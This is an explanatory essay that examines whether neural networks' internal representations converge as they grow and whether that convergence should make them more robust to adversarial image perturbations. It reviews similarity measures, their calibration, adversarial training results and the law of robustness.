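# Representational convergence with scale and adversarial robustness

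## Why might models that grow more alike also grow harder to fool?

A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. Researchers who look inside these networks have found that, by some measures, larger and more capable ones process the same inputs in increasingly similar ways, a trend called representational convergence. Adversarial robustness, a network's resistance to inputs deliberately changed to cause an error, has improved much less. An image classifier may group ordinary photographs much as other classifiers do and still mislabel a photo of a horse after a change that a person would hardly notice.

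Representational convergence and adversarial fragility seem to conflict. Networks with different designs may arrive at similar internal representations because they have learned real structure in the world, but a classifier that had learned what makes a horse a horse should not fail when pixels change by a few levels of brightness. This matters for AI safety because some people in the field hope that machines will learn human concepts more or less automatically. Those concepts would be much more useful if they stayed reliable when something optimizes hard against them.

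### Comparing the insides of two models

A network passes its input through layers of artificial neurons, each of which outputs a number called its activation. The representation of an input is the vector (ordered list) of activations it produces, usually in one chosen layer. Within a single model, similar inputs tend to produce similar vectors. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) gives the example of a language model in which the vector for "dog" is close to those for "pet" and "furry" and farther from the one for "molasses".

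Vectors from two different models can't be meaningfully compared directly, because the twelfth neuron in one network has no particular counterpart in another, and the vectors may not even have the same length. Single neurons are also a poor unit of meaning. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated one neuron, did the same for random combinations of neurons, and found that the images in one collection had as much in common as those in the other.

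The way round this is to compare relations between inputs. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which argues that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, describe a representation $f$ by its kernel, a table of the similarity between every pair of inputs:

$$K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. If one model's vectors are a rotated copy of another's, every entry may differ, but the kernels are identical because rotation leaves inner products unchanged.

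A further score says how well two kernels agree. The one that Huh and colleagues use is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each of $N$ inputs, take the $k$ other inputs that lie closest to it in model $f$ and the $k$ that lie closest in model $g$, and work out what share the two lists have in common. Then average over the inputs:

$$m(f,g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|\,\mathcal{N}^f_k(i) \cap \mathcal{N}^g_k(i)\,|}{k}$$

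A score of 1 means that every input has the same neighbours in both models. For example, if the inputs are the words "dog", "cat", "wolf" and "jellyfish", both models might put "jellyfish" far from "dog", but one might have "cat" as the nearest neighbour of "dog" and the other "wolf". The models then agree perfectly about "dog" if we compare its two nearest neighbours ($k = 2$), but not at all if we compare only the nearest one ($k = 1$). A similarity score therefore means little without its settings. It also depends on the inputs, which in this research have mostly been ordinary pictures and sentences.

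The same method works for models that take different kinds of input, provided the inputs come in pairs. Huh and colleagues fed pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions of those pictures to language models, then checked whether pictures with similar vectors had captions with similar vectors.

### Adversarial examples and how to measure robustness

The term "adversarial examples" also comes from Szegedy and colleagues. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel an image it had classified correctly, and for every image they tried, they found one that was hard to see. Such changes do far more harm than random noise. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they added random noise so strong that a person could hardly read the digits, and about half were still classified correctly. Changes found by search, less than a tenth as large,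 reduced accuracy to zero.

Most later work fixes the permitted size of the change and looks for the one that does the most harm. Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for its correct label and $\theta$ for the network's weights. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker's problem is

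$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image, and the norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ measures its size as the largest change to any single pixel value. The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. An adversarial example is an image $x + \delta$ that the network gets wrong although the correct answer is still $y$. Attackers usually approximate the maximum by taking many small steps that raise the loss, cutting any pixel change that exceeds the budget back to the limit.

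For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual attack budget is $\varepsilon = 8/255$. This means the attacker may shift each colour value, stored on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most 8 steps. In a photograph of a horse, a pixel with a red value of 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128, and a person will normally still see a horse. However, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) shows a horse picture that people stopped labelling "horse" after an attack within this budget. It estimates from a small study with human participants that roughly a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their original label. Strictly speaking, these images are not adversarial examples, but benchmarks still count them as the model's errors.

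Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such small changes matter mainly because their effects add up. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of $n$ input values. An attacker who raises each value with a positive weight by $\varepsilon$, and lowers each value with a negative weight by $\varepsilon$, shifts the sum by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ the sum moves by about $96m$. If the signs of the changes are random instead, they mostly cancel, and with weights of roughly equal size the typical shift is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, or about 55. Other researchers have proposed different explanations, but this one at least accounts for why changes found by search affect a network far more than random noise of the same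 size.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), who built the public leaderboard *RobustBench*, point out that computing it exactly is intractable in general. Researchers instead report accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, which can only overstate robust accuracy, because an attack may miss a change that would fool the model. A defence that only hinders the search will look better than it is. RobustBench therefore runs four different attacks in sequence, each on the images where the previous ones failed.

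Standard training picks the weights that minimize the average loss on ordinary data. Adversarial training puts the attacker's problem inside the designer's:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data. In practice the designer attacks the current network, updates its weights so that it classifies the attacked images correctly, and repeats. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used an early form of this method to cut the error rate under a simple one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. The method works less well against stronger attacks and on harder images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images with standard training. With adversarial training it reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under their hardest attack. By 2024 Bartoldson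 and colleagues had raised accuracy under attack to 74%, when the best accuracy on clean images was close to 100%.

### Natural abstractions and Goodhart's law

Goodfellow and colleagues, who were among the first to study adversarial examples, took them as evidence that even classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts". They compared such a classifier to a Potemkin village because it is convincing on naturally occurring images but obviously fake on improbable ones.

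John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want), takes a more hopeful view of what networks learn. *Alignment By Default* (2020) starts from the observation that many networks trained only to predict their data contain something simple that responds to trees, such as a single neuron or a direction in the space of activations. Prediction alone doesn't require this, since a molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest would predict everything about the trees without any part of it standing for "tree".

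Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, meaning that it keeps the information about a clump of atoms that matters far away and drops the rest. The exact position of a molecule in the bark doesn't affect anything across a field, because noise in the air erases the signal. Any learner with limited capacity that has to predict distant things will therefore benefit from storing the summary, whatever its architecture.

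His follow-up, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), divides the idea into three claims: most physical systems have a far simpler summary that still contains what matters at a distance; these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought; and a wide variety of learners arrive at approximately the same ones. As an example of the first claim, a gear consists of an enormous number of jostling atoms, but an engineer needs only its angle of rotation to predict the rest of the gearbox. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a summary and critique of the programme, works through proofs of several of its mathematical results, but the argument here needs only the informal version.

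Wentworth argued that if the hypothesis is true, alignment becomes far simpler, because machines would learn the concepts people use to frame what they care about. But he thought any data about what people want is at best a proxy for it, and he gave "alignment by default" only about a 10% chance of working.

Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control, and Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts. Demski and Garrabrant describe one way this happens in *Embedded Agency* (2019), where hard optimization leads outside the range in which the measure and the goal were correlated.

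How far optimizing a measure leads away from the goal depends on the errors in the measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is very weak. If extreme discrepancies are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), a higher $M$ goes with a lower $G$ among the highest values of $M$. An attack on a classifier fits the general pattern. The measure is the network's score for "toaster", the goal is a picture of a toaster, and a search for high scores can find a picture that people would call an apple.

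### The argument from convergence to robustness

Put together, these ideas give a reason to expect that larger models will be harder to fool:

1. As models grow, they converge: their representations of the same inputs become more similar.
2. What they converge on are natural abstractions.
3. A model that holds a natural abstraction applies it correctly even to inputs chosen by a search.

If these premises hold, robust accuracy at a fixed attack budget should rise with scale. None of the premises involves adversarial training, so standard training should also produce robustness, given enough data and a large enough network.

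The evidence for or against convergence (premise 1) comes from similarity scores across many models of different sizes. These scores are hard to interpret because each depends on the choice of layer, measure and, above all, inputs. Christopher Wolfram, who studies representational similarity in language models, told Quanta Magazine that a result on one dataset may not carry over to "some weirder dataset".

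Premise 2 needs evidence about where the similarity comes from. Two models trained on the same photographs could be similar because both learned the quirks of those photographs. Similarity between models trained on different data is stronger evidence, and similarity between a vision model and a language model is stronger still. Even in that last case, Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, objects that captions and pictures from Wikipedia contain much the same information by design.

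*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) draws an analogy from biology. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to move fast through water, but the shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid hunt in the same sea with quite different bodies. In the same way, learners under similar pressures may end up with similar concepts that are not the summaries Wentworth has in mind. One reader replied that the pressures to predict well and to use resources sparingly are close to universal, which would make the distinction matter much less. Researchers can study the question by varying the architecture, the data and the training objective and seeing which shared concepts survive. They can also follow Wentworth's plan, which is to simulate a system, calculate which information about it matters at a distance, and check whether networks trained on the simulation learn that information.

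Premise 3 has to be tested with attacks, by measuring robust accuracy in models of different sizes, how often an attack built on one model succeeds against another, and how people react to images that fool a model. Similarity scores on ordinary photographs cannot replace these measurements, because nobody searched for photographs that would fool a model. The premise also goes beyond Wentworth's three claims, which concern the concepts that learners form and use and do not cover inputs selected to make those concepts fail. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an essay on adversarial examples and AI alignment, warns that a function that is right on almost all natural inputs may behave very differently when it is used to guide an enormous search for unnatural ones.

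The essay revisits a 2018 disagreement between two alignment researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected that networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step, would keep "weird squiggles" in what they learn, and that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano guessed that classifying every slightly altered image correctly takes a bigger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly, and that with enough of both, adversarial training (training against attacks) would probably work. His claim is more modest than the conclusion above because it relies on adversarial training, whereas the argument from convergence predicts that scale improves robustness without it.

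## What becomes more similar as models grow?

The argument from convergence begins with the claim that models' representations of the same inputs become more alike as the models grow. Most of the evidence goes back to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which holds that networks trained on enough pictures or sentences recover a common model of the world behind them. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Pictures and sentences correspond to the shadows. Other researchers have since rechecked the measurements, and they agree that some part of the representations converges but disagree about how large that part is.

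### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. Seventeen were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process the patches as a sequence. Sixty were convolutional networks, an older design, each trained on one of many real or synthetic image collections, and one was a network with random weights. To measure competence, they gave every model 19 classification tasks and counted a task as solved if the model reached 80% of the best result among the 78.

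Huh and colleagues grouped models of similar competence and measured mutual nearest-neighbour overlap within each group. Suppose the three nearest neighbours of a picture are {a, b, c} in one model and {b, c, d} in another. The lists share two of three members, so the picture scores 2/3. Using 1,000 photographs of places and ten neighbours for each, they found that models that solved more tasks had more similar representations than weaker models did.

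This comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of competence and training data. The transformers were trained mostly on large collections of natural photographs, while many of the convolutional networks were trained on synthetic images. Strong models may therefore resemble each other partly because they were trained on similar images.

The second test, with 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, is harder to explain that way. The language models came from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) and were trained on text alone. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so Huh and colleagues compared every layer of a language model with every layer of a vision model and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions that were neighbours in its representation matched the pictures that were neighbours in a vision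 model's. Language models that matched vision models more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

The scores were low, however. The highest was about 0.16 out of 1, and unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or reflects major differences between the models.

### Why larger models might converge

Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect convergence. First, fewer representations work well for a thousand tasks than for ten, so models that must do more tasks have fewer options. Predicting text counts as many tasks, because the next word may depend on grammar, geography or arithmetic. Second, if there is a best representation for the usual training objectives, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it, whereas two small networks may learn different approximations. Third,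 a large network could fit the same data in many ways, but training tends to favour simple fits, and they suggest that this tendency grows with size.

They also work out what the endpoint would be in an idealized world. The world consists of separate events, and each kind of observation, such as pixels or words, gives every event its own distinct value. The learner is contrastive, which means that it trains by telling observations that occurred close together from observations paired at random. With enough data and capacity, its vectors satisfy

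$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)} + c$$

The fraction is the probability of observing $x_a$ near $x_b$, divided by the probability of observing $x_a$ at all, and $c$ is a constant. If two things occur together twice as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is $\log 2$. Recording events as pixels or words doesn't change how often they occur together, so a learner trained only on pictures and one trained only on words end up with the same kernel. In this ideal case all their distances match, which is a much stronger similarity than sharing a few neighbours.

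Real observations don't meet these conditions, as Huh and colleagues concede. No photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and no description fully conveys a solar eclipse, so representations of two kinds of input can agree only as far as the information they share allows. Consistent with this, longer and more detailed captions raised the scores. Robotics has not shown the same convergence, and systems built for one narrow purpose may do better with their own shortcuts. Convergence could also have social causes, since researchers tend to prefer systems that resemble people and designs that suit the available hardware.

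### Chance similarity in wide and deep models

Before they chose neighbour overlap, Huh and colleagues tried a more common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), and saw only a very weak trend. CKA compares the two kernels, the tables of similarities between all pairs of inputs, after subtracting averages so that a typical entry is zero. If $\bar{K}$ and $\bar{L}$ are the centred tables,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \bar{K}_{ij}\,\bar{L}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \bar{K}_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \bar{L}_{ij}^2}}$$

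CKA compares two models' tables of pairwise similarities between inputs, much like a correlation coefficient. It is 1 if the tables match up to an overall scale, and it counts every pair of inputs, including unrelated ones. Huh and colleagues doubted that two models need to agree on how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. When they restricted a version of CKA to each input's nearest neighbours, the convergence trend became clearer the fewer neighbours they kept.

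Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores even if their representations have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number $d$ of entries in a model's vectors. The numerator of CKA amounts to a sum of squared covariances between each entry of one model's vectors and each entry of the other's. If the two models' vectors consist of unrelated random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, all the true covariances are zero, but an estimate from $n$ inputs is usually a little off, and its square averages $1/(n-1)$. Squares can't cancel, so the $d^2$ of them add up to about $d^2/(n-1)$. The denominator grows only in proportion to $d$, so the score is of order $d/n$.

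With 1,024 inputs and vectors of 100 entries, two unrelated models would thus get a CKA of about 0.1. Real models are usually wider. In the comparisons that Gröger and colleagues made, $d/n$ ran from 0.19 to 8, so chance similarity was far from negligible. (The simple estimate applies only while $d$ is well below $n$, since CKA can't exceed 1.)

Neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level. If two lists of $k$ neighbours are unrelated, each input in the first list has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of also being in the second. The expected score is therefore $k/(n-1)$ regardless of the models' width, or about 0.01 for $k = 10$ and $n = 1{,}024$.

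The other cause is depth. A vision model with 12 layers and a language model with 32 have 384 pairs of layers, and doubling both depths gives 1,536. Because each score contains some noise, the highest of 1,536 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 384. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this with artificial models made of pure noise, where the highest CKA score was clearly larger with 128 layers than with two. Large models are usually both wider and deeper than small ones, so both causes can make raw scores rise with size.

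Their remedy, null calibration, measures the chance level directly:

1. Compute the score for the real pairing of inputs, taking the maximum over all layer pairs if that is the number to be reported.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that pictures are matched with the wrong captions. Use the same shuffle in every layer and compute the score again, including the maximum.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times, and find the threshold $c$ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
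4. Rescale the real score $s$ to $\max\left(0, \frac{s - c}{1 - c}\right)$.

Calibration sets any score at or below the threshold to 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1. For example, a pair of small models with a CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40 would have a calibrated score of 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17. A pair of large models with a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.52 would also have a calibrated score of about 0.17 (0.08/0.48), so the whole increase in the raw score would come from chance similarity.

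Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, again using the Wikipedia pictures and captions. Before calibration, CKA rose consistently with the language model's capability, though not necessarily by much. The correlation was 0.86, and calibration reduced it to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one set of vectors can be rotated onto another, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. Results were similar for videos and their descriptions when the video models were large enough.

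Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge in which inputs they represent as close together. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis because it concerns relations between things instead of one ideal form. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, since models with fully matching representations would also have matching neighbours. They say that calibrated scores are evidence of convergence but not proof, because similarity has no natural scale.

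The result for neighbours has held up better than the result for CKA. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that calibrating the maximum CKA across layers can remove a real trend. The chance level of CKA is highest in layers where the vectors vary in the most directions. After shuffling, the maximum tends to come from such a layer, even if the real similarity was greatest in another. If that chance level grows fast enough with model size, the threshold rises faster than the score. In the first generation of LLaMA models, calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, and prepared the vectors as Huh and colleagues had, calibration did not change the sign of the trend in CKA. It is still unclear whether similarity across the whole representation grows with model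 size, but raw CKA is clearly not enough to tell.

### How fine the agreement is

Neighbour overlap can still be hard to interpret even when it survives calibration. A thousand pictures drawn from all of Wikipedia will include few of any one kind of thing. A car's nearest neighbour may be a lorry simply because the sample has no other car, and the lorry will be nearest in both models even if they organize cars quite differently.

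Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection from which the nearest neighbours are drawn. For one vision model and one language model, overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. In a larger collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour for a picture of a car might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. Both are sensible neighbours, but they don't count as overlap. Overlap between two models of the same kind, such as two vision models, stayed stable as the collection grew.

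Overlap between vision and language models also stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. At one neighbour per hundred pictures, each picture in a collection of a million has 10,000 neighbours, which is more like a broad category than a set of close matches. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models sort things into the same kinds but arrange the members of each kind differently.

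Shi and colleagues reply that the measure itself causes part of the drop. As pictures are added, the ten nearest neighbours of each picture get closer to it, so a large collection tests agreement over shorter distances than a small one. This helps explain why the scores fall, but it doesn't show any fine-grained agreement between pictures and text. It still seems right to conclude that the models agree on broad categories but mostly not on close neighbours.

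The evidence that similarity increases with capability is also weaker than it first looked. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with newer language models and found that the scores levelled off. With a million pictures, stronger language models had a much smaller advantage. Richer captions raise scores on small collections, but they didn't produce fine-grained agreement.

### Neighbours, trees and distances

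Neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are close, whereas CKA covers all pairs and depends on how similar they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons changed both the scope and the use of exact similarities at once. If CKA shows less convergence, either difference could be the reason. The paper sets out to vary them separately.

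The minimum spanning tree provides a way to compare two models across the whole collection of inputs without relying on exact distances. The algorithm starts with $n$ unconnected inputs and goes through all possible links from shortest to longest, keeping a link only if it joins two groups that are still separate. Once it has kept $n - 1$ links, all the inputs are connected with the smallest possible total length. The score for two models is the share of links that their trees have in common.

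Suppose the inputs are 50 pictures of cats and 50 of ships. The ten nearest neighbours of any cat will probably all be cats, so neighbour lists don't show how the two groups relate. The tree must include a link between a cat and a ship, which is why You and colleagues call it a global measure. In all 204 pairs of vision and language models, the two models shared more links than expected by chance, and the score generally rose with model size. Its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968.

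Shi and colleagues explain that close match by noting that the tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, because no shorter link could have connected that input earlier. These links make up at least half of every tree, and they made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared in the pairs studied. The tree score is therefore mostly a local measure with a single neighbour. The remaining links, which bridge larger groups, also matched more often than chance. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size, so the evidence for global convergence is much weaker than the tree scores suggest.

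The other half of the comparison, between relations and distances, gave a clearer result. You and colleagues kept the same neighbours and links but gave each shared one a weight that depends on how well the two models agree about its length:

$$w_{ij} = e^{-|\ln r_{ij}|/\tau}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the distance between inputs $i$ and $j$ in one model divided by their distance in the other. To remove differences in overall scale, each distance is first divided by a typical large distance in its own model. If the two scaled distances are equal, $r_{ij}$ is 1 and the shared link keeps its full weight of 1. A smaller $\tau$ reduces the weight more for the same mismatch. If one scaled distance is 10% larger than the other, the link's weight is 0.91 at $\tau = 1$, 0.39 at $\tau = 0.1$, and less than 0.0001 at $\tau = 0.01$.

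The scores fell quickly as You and colleagues made the test stricter. This is the share of the original score, averaged over all 204 pairs, that was left:

| Strictness | Neighbour overlap | Spanning trees |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau = 1$ | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| $\tau = 0.1$ | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| $\tau = 0.01$ | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some fall is inevitable because a stricter test lowers every weight. The flatter rise with model size is more informative, and it appeared for both neighbours and trees. Larger models agree more about which inputs belong together, but their agreement about how far apart the inputs are improves much less. The same pattern appeared with videos and their descriptions, and with another distance measure that follows the local shape of the data. Gröger and colleagues had already seen a sign of it when a version of CKA that emphasizes short distances showed no alignment after calibration.

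Many pairs still scored above chance under strict settings. At $\tau = 0.0001$, for example, 89.7% of pairs did so on neighbours and 40.2% on trees. This is weak evidence that their distances match, because shuffled pairings share far fewer neighbours to begin with, and that alone can put a pair above chance.

Training objectives may partly explain why distances differ between models. Shi and colleagues analysed two contrastive learners that see the same data but minimize different losses. In their simplified model, a squared distance $D$ in the first learner becomes $2(1 - e^{-D/(2t)})$ in the second, where $t$ is a constant. With $t = 0.5$, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73. The order is the same, so every neighbour list and spanning tree is identical, but the larger squared distance is no longer twice the smaller, and more data won't change that. Models can therefore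 learn the same relations but different distances. However, several of the theory's predictions failed in networks that didn't meet its assumptions.

### Shared data and shared design

Even if convergence were firmly established, the source of the similarity would still be uncertain. Vision models learn from photographs that people chose to take, and language models learn from what people wrote about much the same things. Many of the large datasets are overlapping samples of the internet. Adding satellite images or medical scans broadens the data, but people also designed the instruments that produce them and decided where to point them. Models may therefore be converging on the world as people record it, at the scale of dogs and chairs. A network trained only on simulations of quantum systems or galaxies might organize its inputs quite differently.

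Shared architecture may also contribute to similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, reports that untrained models were more similar (average CKA 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). It attributes the remaining similarity to common architecture and data. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three models with the usual text-generating architecture were more similar to each other, by CKA, than to a model that reads text in both directions. Architecture predicted similarity better than the source of the training data did. However, neighbour overlap didn't separate the two groups, and the study doesn't establish the cause.

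These results limit what one can conclude from similarity between language models, but they don't explain the match between vision and language. A picture and its caption have no pixels or words in common, so a shared design can hardly make their neighbours match. The results also don't address the trend with size, because they compare trained models with untrained ones, not large models with small ones.

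Some evidence also comes from models trained on different data. Huh and colleagues describe work by Lenc and Vedaldi, who joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another through a simple trained connection. The combined network still worked well when one network had been trained on pictures of objects and the other on pictures of places, although early layers were easier to exchange than late ones. Huh and colleagues themselves compared how often colours appear near each other in photographs with the vectors that language models produce for colour words. Both gave roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive, in which orange lies between red and yellow.

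Brains offer a further comparison because they weren't trained on a web archive, although they too learn at the human scale. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and found that larger language models tend to predict people's brain activity better. In one of those studies, Lin and colleagues controlled for the length of the models' vectors by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions. The benefit of size then shrank or even reversed, which looks like the width problem again.

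A more modest reading of the hypothesis avoids much of the objection. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes it as the claim that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations, and it makes no claim about reality as such. If the observations come from people, the shared model will reflect human concerns. That could still help with alignment, because models would share many human concepts as long as developers train them on human data. But this reading is weaker than the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts similar concepts in a wide variety of learners, including those trained on data that no person selected.

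### Ordinary inputs and missing distances

All of these scores come from ordinary photographs, captions, videos and sentences. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) stresses that a set of representations depends on the inputs as well as on the model, so models alone are unlikely to explain how similar two sets are. Null calibration doesn't remove the effect of the inputs, because it shuffles which picture goes with which caption without changing the pictures. None of the comparisons included images altered to cause errors. The main ones also used models without adversarial training, and such training could change what networks share. Even a perfect score would not show how the models respond to attacked inputs.

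Distances, where convergence is weakest, matter directly for attacks. A perturbation budget limits how far an attacker can move an image in pixel space, but the attack's success depends on how far the representation moves as a result and how far it must move before the label changes. Neighbour lists contain neither of these lengths. Two models could have the same neighbours for every photograph in a collection, and therefore a neighbour overlap of 1, yet respond very differently to a change of 8/255 per colour value. The change might move a picture of a horse a hundredth of the way to the nearest deer in one model and all the way there in the other.

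## How much more robust do models become as they grow?

Researchers attack models of different sizes and compare how far small changes to the input move each model's output. The results seem to conflict, largely because some researchers studied larger models with standard training and others studied larger models with adversarial training. The results also depend on the attacker's computing budget, since a longer search finds mistakes that a shorter one misses.

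### Why a smooth fit needs many parameters

There is a mathematical reason to expect size to help. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model needs far more parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) to fit its training data smoothly than to fit it at all. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it:

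$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) = \sup_{x \neq x'} \frac{|f(x) - f(x')|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

Suppose a positive output means "horse", a picture of a horse gets an output of 0.8, and the Lipschitz constant is 2. An attacker has to move the picture by at least 0.4 to change the answer. A low constant therefore guarantees some robustness, as long as the model classifies the original picture correctly.

The law concerns a model with $p$ parameters and $n$ training examples, each consisting of $d$ input values and a label. With high probability, any fit that meets the conditions below satisfies

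$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where the symbol $\gtrsim$ leaves out constants and logarithms. With 10,000 examples of 100 values each, about 10,000 parameters are enough to fit the labels, but the square root is then 10. It comes down to 1 only at a million parameters, which is $nd$. The conditions are:

- The parameters are not astronomically large, and a small change to them changes the output only slightly.
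- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function of them is nearly constant over most inputs. Formally, for a function with Lipschitz constant $L$, the probability of landing at least $t$ away from the average is at most $2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$ for some constant $c$.
- The labels contain noise with average variance $\sigma^2$, and the model's squared error on the training data is lower than that by at least $\eta$. In other words, it has fitted some of the noise.

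The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1. Isoperimetry prevents a smooth function from being near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others, so for at least one of these values, the probability that the function is near it is at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. A fixed function therefore matches $n$ coin flips with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$ for one of them to have a real chance of fitting the labels. Solving for $L$ gives the square root in the law.

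A model can meet this minimum and still be useless. Bubeck and Sellke show that about $nd$ parameters are enough for a smooth fit by putting a smooth bump around each training input, with the label as its height. The function is zero outside the bumps, and in high dimensions nearly every new input falls there, so the model memorizes the training labels but can't predict new ones.

Adding parameters does not guarantee even a smooth fit. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) describes work by Bombari and colleagues on simplified networks. Models that train only a final layer on top of fixed random units stayed non-robust at every size, while another simplified type reached the bound once it had about $nd$ parameters.

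Whether the bound includes the factor $d$ also depends on the data. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the isoperimetry condition and proved a bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, without the $d$, for arbitrary bounded data. Peter proved that the original bound still holds under a condition weaker than isoperimetry, which allows more extreme values, if $p$ is not much larger than $n$. For larger models, the guarantee weakens to requiring only about $n\sqrt{d}$ parameters for a smooth fit.

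Bubeck and Sellke applied the law to real images in a discussion they call highly speculative. The number of pixels probably overstates $d$, because real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, they took an effective dimension of 15 to 150, so a robust model would need about 1 to 10 million parameters under the law. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks rose from roughly 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. This is closer to the law's estimate than to the classical rule of one parameter per example.

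The same reasoning gave an estimate of 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion, so Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were too small. But they also mentioned a published estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. With 14 million images, that would give 560 million parameters, a size that robust networks had already reached. The prediction is too sensitive to the effective dimension to explain why networks are still fragile.

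The law applies only to models that fit their labels more closely than the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early could avoid its conclusion. A model that sees each example only once may also never fit its labels that closely.

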